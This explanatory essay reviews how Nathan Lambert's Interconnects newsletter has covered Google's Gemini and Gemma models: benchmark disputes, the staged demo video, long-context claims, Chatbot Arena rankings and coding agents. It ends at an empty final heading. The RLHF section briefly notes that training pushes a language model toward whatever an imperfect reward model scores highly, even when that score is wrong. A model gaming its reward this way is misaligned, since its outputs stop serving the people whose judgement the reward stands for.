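# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects on Google's Gemini and Gemma models

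## Nathan Lambert's newsletter and Google's two model families

Interconnects is a newsletter in which the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains how companies and research groups train, release and use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since December 2023 he has written there about Google's two model families, Gemini and Gemma. Google sells Gemini as a service, both in its own apps and to programmers at other companies. It publishes Gemma's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the models.

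*Interconnects* has a fairly small, technical readership. In mid-2026 Lambert wrote in the newsletter that it had just over 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of them paying, and that its core readers were laboratory researchers, investors, policymakers and students. He calls the writing raw, a record of how his thinking develops. Many posts are quick reviews of new models, and he published his review of Gemma 3 the day after Google released it.

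### A reviewer who also built models

Lambert earned a doctorate at Berkeley, where he worked on robotics and reinforcement learning, and joined the AI company Hugging Face in May 2022. *Nathan Lambert*, a short biography by the research training programme MATS, also lists an internship at DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he got little done at Hugging Face until ChatGPT appeared. Then his explainer on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots on people's preferences, went viral, and the company had him form a team around it.

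In October 2023, two months before Google released the first Gemini model, Lambert moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. He led post-training, the later stage of a model's training, for its OLMo models. He left in June 2026 and, according to Interconnects, now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI.

OLMo competed with Gemma. Both are free to download, come in similar sizes, and suit researchers and companies who want a model they can run and alter themselves. So until June 2026, Lambert judged Gemma partly as someone building a rival model.

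*Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, published in *Interconnects* in March 2025, is both Ai2's launch post for its largest model and a review of Google's new one. (The "32B" means 32 billion parameters, or weights.) Lambert wrote there that OLMo 2 32B and the 27B Gemma 3 scored about the same after the first stage of training, but that Gemma scored far better after post-training. Post-training was his own job, which makes the concession seem more credible. Later that spring, he wrote in *Interconnects* that the small OLMo 2 1B was "competitive with Gemmas and Llamas of comparable size". That claim deserves less weight because he was describing his own product.

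Some of his other ties give him reasons to favor Google. Google Cloud supplied 160 machines with eight graphics processors each for OLMo 2 32B, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) credits Google's engineers with helping to find slow machines and speed up the network. Lambert also founded the ATOM Project, which has argued since August 2025 for investment in American open models and tracks how much people use such models. Gemma is an American open model, so a strong Gemma helps his case even where OLMo compared poorly with it. Since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and to Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data made by experts.

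The conflict of interest is weaker with Gemini. Lambert himself put OLMo far from the frontier in performance, and nobody choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT would have considered OLMo. His preferences matter more here, because he wants AI research done in public and Google publishes little about how it trains Gemini.

### The releases

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, announced the first Gemini in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) described three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones. All three were multimodal, trained from the start on images, audio and video as well as text. Pro went straight into Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and a week later developers could use it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Google held Ultra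 back for safety checks and released it to the public in February 2024, a week before announcing the next generation.

Gemma draws on the research and technology behind Gemini, but Google trains it separately, so downloading Gemma does not give anyone a copy of Gemini. Gemma is also much smaller. Gemma 3, for instance, comes in four sizes from 1B to 27B parameters, small enough to run on a single machine.

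| Release | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | Ultra, Pro and Nano |
| Gemini 1.5 | 15 February 2024 | Pro model with an experimental window of 1 million tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Reasoning model |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Next flagship generation |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Model from the faster, cheaper Flash line |
| Gemini 4 | Autumn 2026 | Several models, with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
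| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | First open-weight family |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | Second generation |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Four sizes; the larger ones take images as well as text |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | First Gemma under a standard open-source licence |

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Gemini 1.5 also adopted a design called mixture of experts, which Google (2024) described as routing each request to a group of smaller "expert" networks. The model then uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a large model can answer with as little computation as a smaller one.

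### How a language model learns

Google does not publish Gemini's training recipe, so OLMo 2 32B is a better example. Its training began with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text. Whenever it gives the true next token too low a probability, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Ai2 went through a collection of 3.9 trillion tokens about one and a half times, then continued training on a smaller selection of better documents, with extra mathematics and academic writing. These two steps took over 90 per cent of the training budget and produced a base model, which can continue a text in any style but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

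Post-training makes the base model useful and well behaved. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning; learning from preferences, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a problem such as a sum. Ai2 used all three on OLMo 2 32B.

The classic recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, and it goes like this:

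1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score. If two answers score r and s, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^(−(r − s))).
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty normally stops it from drifting too far from where it started.

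The weak point is step 2. The reward model stands in for human judgment and can be wrong, and step 3 pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

Used on its own, "fine-tuning" means training a finished model further for a particular use, such as answering a company's customers. The term "supervised fine-tuning" refers to a stage in making the original model. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune Gemma at home, but Gemini customers can adapt the model only through Google's cloud service and only as far as Google allows.

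### Open weights, open recipes and licences

Whether Gemma is "open source", as people often call it, depends on what they think must be open. Gemma has open weights, which means anyone can download the trained model and run it. OLMo is fully open, which means it also comes with its training data, code and recipe, so others can repeat the training or trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data.

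Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Lambert gave two reasons for this in his Gemma 3 post: publishing the data invites legal trouble, and publishing the recipe helps competitors.

A company can release the same weights under a strict or a generous licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions, which Lambert sorts into revenue limits (a company needs a separate agreement if its sales exceed some level), branding rules, and restrictions on use. He does not count such licences as open source, and he notes that courts have tested few of them.

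Gemma 1 to 3 had custom terms that restricted use, and Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. The change gave people more freedom to use Gemma but no new information about how Google trained it. Lambert cares about both the licence and the training details, because a restrictive licence puts off companies whose lawyers see a risk, while unreleased training data mostly hurts researchers.

### Tests and votes

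When Google or Lambert calls a model good, the evidence is usually a test score, a ranking by votes, or Lambert's own use of the model. Two tests and one ranking matter most here.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history, law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. Marking is automatic, which helped make MMLU the standard comparison in 2023. But its questions are public and can leak into training data, some of its official answers are wrong, and once the best models score near the top, a gap of a point or two between them means little. Scores also depend on how the tester presents the questions, which is why people disputed the 90.0 per cent that Google reported for Gemini Ultra.

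Humanity's Last Exam was a response to tests like MMLU becoming too easy. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in early 2025, with 2,500 questions by specialists in many fields, some multiple-choice and the rest with a short exact answer. The organisers tested candidate questions on the leading models of the day and removed those the models could answer. Initial scores were low partly because of this filtering, which matters when interpreting the fast rise that followed. The exam measures expert knowledge and closed-ended reasoning, and provides little evidence of whether a model can complete a long piece of work.

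Developers can also train towards any public test. Lambert argued in *Interconnects* in October 2026 that developers who know what a test looks like can more easily make helpful training data, and that even the best open-model laboratories do this a little. Hiding the questions makes this harder, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Lambert would rather have the transparency.

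Chatbot Arena works without an answer key. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before learning which models they were. From a very large number of such votes the site works out a rating for each model, on the scale that chess players know as Elo. If D is the first model's rating minus the second's, then

expected win rate of the first model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

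A model can top the table by what looks like a wide margin and still lose nearly half of its contests with the runner-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by about 40 points when it came out. With a lead of that size, the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), or about 0.557, so the leader should win about 56 votes in 100 and lose 44, leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points gives a win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

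A 40-point lead can still be solid evidence if there are enough votes. Over 100 direct contests between two equally good models, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points either way, so a 56–44 split could easily be luck. Over 1,000 contests, chance moves the result by only about 1.6 points, so a 56 per cent win rate would be hard to attribute to luck.

Chatbot Arena voters can prefer a reply because it is friendlier, longer or better laid out, and many cannot tell whether a technical answer is correct. The Elo formula is the same as the reward model's formula in RLHF, but on a different scale. Both turn a difference in scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer, so a company that is good at RLHF is training its models for something very close to what Chatbot Arena counts. Lambert, who is known for his work on RLHF, has stayed undecided about how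 far to trust the ranking. In his Gemma 3 post, he thought the votes might reflect some real share of everyday use, and that small models might do very well there. But his chats felt better as soon as he switched to GPT-4.5, a much larger model, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to measure the difference.

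## The first Gemini launches, December 2023 to February 2024

When Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, the public could not yet use Gemini Ultra, the largest model, so people had to judge it from Google's test scores and a promotional video. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, replied on 12 December with a slightly higher score for OpenAI's GPT-4. Lambert criticized both Google and Microsoft that week in *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, published on Interconnects.

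### Scores that rivals could not check

Lambert's main complaint was about access to Ultra. Microsoft had used elaborate prompting to raise GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, then compared the result with Google's figure for Ultra. A fair comparison required prompting Ultra the same way, but Microsoft did not have the model. Lambert thought Google's launch page was no better. Its chart put Ultra above both GPT-4 and human experts, and joined the scores with a line although there was no data between them. Lambert wrote that without a fair comparison, "the numbers are marketing, not science".

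He accused the companies of comparing scores "without the ability to evaluate their competitor", but he was partly wrong about Google. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-4, and Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes MMLU results that Google collected from GPT-4 in November. Microsoft, however, could not test Google's model.

Lambert also warned that a company that keeps its training data secret may have trained on the test questions, and that outsiders cannot check. Google's report shows how easily training data can change a score. Ultra scored 87.8 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After Google trained it for another hundred steps on web extracts matching the test's own training set, it scored 96.0 per cent, even with fewer examples in the prompt. Google published the lower figure in its main comparison, but another developer might have published the higher one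 without outsiders knowing about the extra training.

### How Gemini Ultra reached 90 per cent

Google's headline MMLU score was 90.04 per cent, just above the 89.8 per cent that the exam's creators estimated for human experts. The launch chart set it against 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, but the two figures came from different methods. GPT-4's was "5-shot", meaning that the prompt held five sample questions with their answers before the real one. Ultra's came from a method Google labels CoT@32. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The method works like this:

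1. The model tackles the same question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the attempts differ.
2. A program counts the final answers.
3. If the share of attempts behind the most common answer passes a set threshold, that answer stands.
4. If not, the program throws away all 32 and uses the "greedy" answer, which the model gives without written reasoning by always taking the likeliest next token.

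Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using a set of validation questions.

Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent. On one question, 23 attempts end in C, five in B, three in A and one in D. The method answers C, which has 72 per cent. On a second question, 13 attempts end in B, 11 in C, five in A and three in D. A plain majority vote would answer B, but B has only 41 per cent, so the method falls back on the greedy answer, which might well be C.

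Lambert called this "32-shot learning", which is a slip. A shot is a worked example in the prompt, whereas the 32 here counts attempts at one question. He also thought the mismatch with GPT-4's method a minor detail, but it decided which model came first:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, each company's own figure | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer, both run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% |
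| 32 chains of thought, no fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| CoT@32 | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Neither the chains nor the greedy answers alone got Ultra past 85 per cent. The last five points came entirely from questions on which the chains disagreed, because CoT@32 and a majority vote give the same answer on all the others. GPT-4 gained nothing from falling back to the greedy answer. The 90 per cent is therefore a real result for Ultra combined with a particular procedure, which generates more than 30 answers per question, while a chatbot user normally gets one.

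GPT-4's lead in the single-answer rows depends heavily on who ran the test. It is 2.7 points with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, and 0.2 points when Google ran both models. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) concluded that the two models were probably about equal, which fits these numbers well.

### Microsoft's 0.06 points

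Microsoft's researchers had developed Medprompt for medical exams. The method involves prompting a model several times and combining its answers. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) reports that it took GPT-4 to 89.1 per cent on MMLU with five calls per question and to 89.56 per cent with twenty. The researchers then added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two sets of answers, which brought GPT-4 to 90.10 per cent, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra. They noted that Google's team had used a related technique.

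MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so a lead of 0.06 points is about ten questions. On a test of that length, chance alone would typically shift a score of 90 per cent by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 16,000), or about 0.24 points, which is four times the lead. Microsoft published its scripts, but outsiders could not reproduce the result at the time because the method relied on the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its candidate answers, which the public API did not yet supply.

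Microsoft also listed six other tests on which GPT-4 beat Ultra, some by much wider margins. GPT-4 scored 68.4 per cent on competition mathematics to Ultra's 53.2, and 87.8 on a coding test to Ultra's 74.4. Google had measured only 52.9 for GPT-4 on the same mathematics problems. Lawrence Chan, who works on testing AI models, read Microsoft's code and reported in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) that scores like these came from using GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, and not from clever prompting.

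The affair made Lambert trust OpenAI and Anthropic more. He thought they were too busy building good models for contests of this kind, while Google and Microsoft had to think about their share prices. Chan found that within months OpenAI and Anthropic were both making uneven benchmark comparisons too. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7 per cent, achieved with chain of thought, with rivals' scores achieved without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent without chain of thought. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, though OpenAI had since released better versions of GPT-4.

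Chan advised treating gaps of less than one point as meaningless and large ones as some evidence. That seems more useful than Lambert's advice to ignore scores before a release and chat with the models instead, because nobody could chat with Ultra until February.

### The staged video

The video, "Hands-on with Gemini", drew a million views in about a day. In it, a person draws a duck, moves a ball of paper between cups and makes hand gestures, while a voice, presented as Gemini's, comments without delay. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had filmed the footage first, then given Gemini still frames from it with typed prompts, so the conversation was not live.

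Google had published some of the real exchanges on launch day. In one scene of the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini at once recognises rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) shows how Gemini responded to the stills one at a time. It recognised the open hand, but interpreted the fist as someone knocking on a door and the two fingers as the number two. It named the game only after Chen, a creative director at Google, put all three pictures in one prompt and added a hint that this was a game.

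TechCrunch found a similar discrepancy in a scene with drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth. In the video, the person asks only whether the order is correct, but the actual prompt included instructions to consider the distance from the Sun and explain the reasoning.

In a notice in the video, Google said only that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's outputs. The video's description included a link to Chen's post.

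Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied that "all the user prompts and outputs in the video are real, shortened for brevity", and that the video was meant to inspire developers. He also posted a session in which Gemini put the planets in order without the hint about distance, but only after he told it that it was an expert on planets. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, went further at a conference on 11 December, saying "The video is completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

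The outputs do seem to have been real. The claim about the prompts is harder to accept, because removing a hint not only saves time but also makes Gemini appear to have solved a puzzle without help. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reported that some Google employees made much the same criticism inside the company.

In his post on evaluations, Lambert criticizes the charts but does not comment on the video. The nearest thing to a comment is in the notes to *Everyone wants fair benchmarks, but do you even lift?*, an episode of The Retort, the podcast he hosts with the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert. The notes list "faked demos" among the topics but do not mention Google.

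### Gemini 1.5 and the ten-million-token window

On 15 February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis presented Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model* as a mid-size model that performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra on Google's tests while using less computing power. They credited part of the gain to the mixture-of-experts design. The bigger news was the context window, which would grow from 32,000 tokens in Gemini 1.0 to 128,000 for most users of 1.5 Pro. A limited group of developers could try 1 million tokens, enough for about 700,000 words or an hour of video, and Google had gone up to 10 million in research.

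Lambert wrote the next day, in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context*, that 10 million "almost doesn't make sense". The arithmetic explains why. It is 78 times the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4 could handle. Nearly all language models are Transformers, which rely on a step called attention that compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At 128,000 tokens there are about 8 billion pairs to compare. At 10 million there are about 50 trillion, some 6,100 times as many. (The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the text, so the total cost would rise by less than that.)

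Lambert took this to mean that the model "isn't a Transformer". He guessed that Google had found a way to pass information through part of the model without attention. Some people suggested Mamba, a published design that keeps a running summary of its input instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Lambert thought Google had more likely built its own design, tuned to its chips.

Google's announcement is evidence against Lambert's guess. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini 1.5 builds on Google's research on "Transformer and MoE (mixture of experts) architecture". Such Transformers usually keep attention and use the experts to replace another part of the network. Lambert's other clue was a chart on which the model became more accurate with the longest contexts. But the *Gemini* report shows a similar trend for the first generation, which Google describes as a Transformer. Those models' predictions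 of the next token kept improving up to the end of the 32,000-token window. So the guess looks wrong, at least in the strong form Lambert gave it. Google attributed the longer window to "a series of machine learning innovations" that it did not name, so Gemini 1.5 could still use a form of attention that saves computation by skipping many of the pairs.

Google's evidence that the model could use so much text came mostly from the needle in a haystack test, in which a tester hides one fact in a long document and asks the model for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the fact 99 per cent of the time in documents of up to 1 million tokens. This is a strong result, and it shows that the model can retrieve facts from distant text. But finding one fact is easier than comparing legal clauses across a thousand pages, because the fact sits in one place and often has little to do with the text around it.

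### Can a long prompt replace fine-tuning?

A harder test used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can hardly have learned it in training. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar book, a word list, and 375 sentences paired with English translations. Google put such material in the prompt and reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same content.

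Lambert concluded from this that "fine-tuning is no longer needed for capabilities," since users could now tell a model how to behave in the prompt. He added that fine-tuning would be cheaper for anyone with a great many requests. In December, he had already predicted that prompts would be by far the fastest way to personalise a model.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, checked what Gemini had got out of the book. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper sibling of Pro, and separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how far the characters and words matched a reference translation:

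| In the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Gemini translated into English as well with a fifth of the book as with all of it. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but this lead fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the example sentences with word-by-word notes. The share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well. Gemini seems to have used the book mainly as a phrasebook.

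Aycock and colleagues also doubted the comparison with a human learner. Google had asked one person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, to produce translations and then grade them alongside the model's.

Their fine-tuning results were mixed. They trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini given the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English. Fine-tuned Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower than Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. So Lambert's claim holds for a Gemini customer with this one task, but someone free to choose another model could get similar quality into Kalamang without paying to process 100,000 tokens for every prompt.

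The broader idea, that the right words in a prompt can teach a model nearly anything, has held up less well. Microsoft revisited its own prompting method in *From Medprompt to o1*, a later study of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. On medical questions, o1-preview comfortably beat GPT-4 with Medprompt without any special prompting, and adding worked examples to its prompt made it worse. The improvement came from how OpenAI had trained the model, not from fine-tuning by a customer, but two years of clever prompting had not given GPT-4 the same capability.

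Researchers also kept looking for ways to put a text into a model's weights. *SIEVE* (2026) tests one such method on Kalamang, using a 50,000-token version of the grammar book, and treats the long prompt as the baseline to beat.

### The image backlash

Gemini attracted criticism again within a week of the 1.5 announcement, this time for its pictures of people. Users found that it generated racially diverse Nazis, and Google apologised for "missing the mark". Lambert (2024) discussed this on 22 February in *Google ships it*, a post mostly about the first Gemma models. He thought Google had corrected too strongly for bias, and compared the case with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had received similar complaints. Image models learn stereotypes from their training pictures, so developers adjust them to produce more variety. An adjustment that suits a request for "a doctor" gives absurd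 results for a German soldier of 1943.

Lambert attributed the failure to technical difficulty. Researchers had told him that RLHF and safety training are much harder for multimodal models than for text-only ones, so he expected "more of a blip than a major story". He also welcomed Google's new willingness to ship products early and thought some bumps were inevitable.

His explanation rests on those conversations, and it may understate Google's responsibility. Developers can also correct for bias outside training, for instance by adding an instruction to the user's request without telling the user. If Google did that, the problem was a badly written instruction, and a few historical test prompts would have exposed it before launch. But "blip" has held up as a forecast about Gemini's standing among models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of Chatbot Arena thirteen months later.

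## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Lambert's view of Google since 2025

Lambert reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day Google launched it in March 2025, and it impressed him far more than the first Gemini had. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, he wrote that it brought the biggest jump in test scores in quite some time and that Google had the best models again. But he thought Google might waste the lead, because its products were much worse than its models. He has returned to that gap in most of his later judgements of Gemini.

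### The scores at launch

Gemini 2.5 Pro entered Chatbot Arena more than 40 Elo points ahead of the next model, enough to win about 56 votes in 100 against it. New leaders are usually barely ahead. Lambert called this the second-biggest jump by a new leader in the site's history, after the one GPT-4 Turbo made over Claude 1. He thought the older record had been easier to set because developers were not yet really training their models for Arena, as he assumed they were by 2025.

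The other striking result was 18.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, without web search or other tools. Lambert had singled out the same exam when OpenAI launched Deep Research, which gathers its answers from the web, so he was impressed to see a model do well without such tools.

That score of 18.8 per cent would be poor now. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations. When the new version of the index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on HLE-Diamond with 68 per cent, scoring 78 per cent on the reasoning questions and 58 per cent on the knowledge questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later. The rise from 18.8 to 68 per cent took 19 months, though it is not an exact measure of progress because the two exams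 have different questions.

Lambert could say little about how Google had done it. Google credited a much better base model and improved post-training but gave no details. It also had not yet published prices for developers, which might have been a clue to the model's size. He called the result a "brute force approach", meaning a big model that writes a lot of reasoning before every answer.

### Could Google have gamed the ranking?

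A month later Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could privately test several variants of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. In their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a similar test. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds rival models.)

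Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it published scores only for models that developers released. It saw nothing unfair in one company submitting more variants than another, and said that private testing helps developers learn which version people prefer.

Luck in choosing among variants cannot explain much of a 40-point lead. If Google had tested 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, chance would typically move each rating by about 6 points, and the luckiest variant would look about 13 points better than it was. That advantage would shrink as the released model collected new votes.

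It is harder to rule out that Google tuned the model to please Arena's visitors, since it had almost a fifth of the data and could have trained on it for that purpose. So the 40 points may exaggerate how much better Gemini 2.5 Pro was. But the model also topped the leaderboard of the data company Scale AI and did well on Humanity's Last Exam, neither of which depends on visitors' votes. It also seems unlikely that voters were won over by the model's charm, since Lambert found it bland to talk to. I still think it was the strongest model of that month, but I am less confident about the size of its lead.

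### The case for a platform

Lambert's advice to Google in the same post runs roughly as follows:

1. Google has leading models, its own chips and a cloud business. Because it controls everything from the chip to the model, it can often sell the best models at the lowest prices.
2. People already have the habit of using ChatGPT. Lambert thought only better models on a free plan could break it, but Google was charging for Gemini Advanced and had not worked out how to put advertisements in a chatbot.
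3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before every answer, so even a simple question takes seconds to get its first word. Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and OpenAI all let users switch reasoning on or off.
4. Delay and a bland personality do not matter to an agent, a model that carries out a long task in the background.
5. Google should therefore sell Gemini to people who build agents, through Google Cloud and its developer site AI Studio. It should also make Gemini work properly in Docs, Sheets, YouTube and Android, where Lambert thought its efforts had "pretty much failed completely".

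Lambert thought fixing these products was more urgent than training better models. He also placed more value on the free Gemma 3 models, as a way to attract developers, than on Gemini Advanced subscribers.

The third step is weak as long-term strategy, because Google could fix the problem with a switch. The second is more important. Lambert quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected a site with a billion daily users to be worth more in five years than the best model. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, but Lambert largely agreed that the value would go to sites with users. Lambert could still tell Google to stop competing with ChatGPT, because Google has Search and because subscriptions have never been the core business of the world's largest companies. But if people start asking a chatbot instead of using Search, Google can hardly leave chat to OpenAI.

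### What Google's figures show

Google kept competing in chat and did better than Lambert expected. In May 2025, Pichai said the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 650 million that October and 750 million in February 2026. ChatGPT was still ahead, with 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which is harder to reach than 800 million monthly users. But the Gemini app added 350 million monthly users in nine months, so Google is not obviously losing in chat.

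AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, reached 1.5 billion monthly users by May 2025 and 2 billion by July. Lambert had already called them a success. The figures show Google's reach through Search, but they are weak evidence of demand because the summaries appear whether or not users ask for them.

The cloud figures fit his advice better. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose from $12.3 billion at the start of 2025 to $17.7 billion at the end, and its annual growth rate from 28 to 48 per cent. Gemini's share of this is unclear, because Google Cloud also sells office software and rents chips to other AI developers, including Anthropic.

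Google's token counts grew even faster, from 9.7 trillion a month in spring 2024 to 480 trillion in spring 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. Some of this growth comes from reasoning, which uses many more tokens for the same question. Alphabet also said customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute through the API, which is about 300 trillion a month, or just under a quarter of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products.

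Google has also tried to build the kind of platform Lambert wanted. Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview with the head of AI Studio, describes Antigravity, a single agent harness that now connects Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio. A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and check the results.

### Gemini 3 and the coding agents

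The first agents to change how Lambert worked came from companies other than Google. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can edit a whole software project with little supervision. Lambert dates the breakthrough to December 2025, when people began using Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model.

Many commentators thought Google had retaken the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, but by February 2026 Lambert disagreed. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he wrote that Gemini had "effectively no impact at the frontier of coding agents" and that people had hailed Gemini 3 "as a false king". He considered coding agents the area most likely to bring dramatic progress, so he did not see a model as the leader if it did well on ordinary tests but had no impact there.

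He had also changed his mind about test scores. In 2023 he had dismissed companies' scores as marketing, and in March 2025 he relied on them, with caveats, to show how good Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Now he wrote that he had barely looked at scores for the two new coding models. He compared the models on everyday work, such as tidying up a branch of code and submitting it for review. Claude generally interpreted his requests correctly, while Codex sometimes skipped files or put things in strange places.

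Lambert explained the change by saying that improvements up to about Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had been easy to feel in a chatbot. This does not quite match his review at the time, in which he wrote that chat felt like the wrong way to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also admitted that he had doubted Anthropic's bet on coding in May 2025, because announcements from OpenAI and Google, such as gold-medal results in mathematics, had distracted him. He had written in March 2025 that Gemini suited agents, but he had not foreseen which company would benefit first.

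In May 2026, Lambert repeated that Gemini had no meaningful competitor to Claude Code and Codex (Interconnects, 2026). His evidence was thin this time, since he said he still needed to do much more testing of Gemini 3.5 Flash and relied on reviews to conclude that it could not replace the tools he used. He suggested that the model suited Google's existing products, such as Search and YouTube, even if Google had not designed it specifically for them.

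The timing was also unfavourable to Google, because in May Lambert was comparing his favourite tools with a Flash model while Google's next large model was still months away. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that when Argon appeared on 30 September, it was Google's first commercial model above the cheaper Flash class in more than seven months. Lambert's point about the missing product still stands, since customers can only use what a company sells.

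He also used Google's failure to argue that open-weight models were further behind than their scores suggested. If even Google had no good coding agent, he did not expect the much poorer open-model labs to build one soon. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Google has about 25 per cent of the available computing power, compared with 11 per cent for OpenAI and 6 per cent for Anthropic. Those figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic built the leading coding agent with about a quarter of Google's computing power. Google's problem was therefore probably focus, and an open-model lab with better focus might overtake it.

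By October, an open-weight model had outscored Gemini on one test, FrontierCode 2.0, which gives a model 132 tasks from real software projects and assesses whether the projects' maintainers would accept its changes. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 28 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46 per cent. This undermines Lambert's use of Google as a ceiling for open models, though he was talking about agents people actually work with, which the test does not measure.

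### The trouble with a single number

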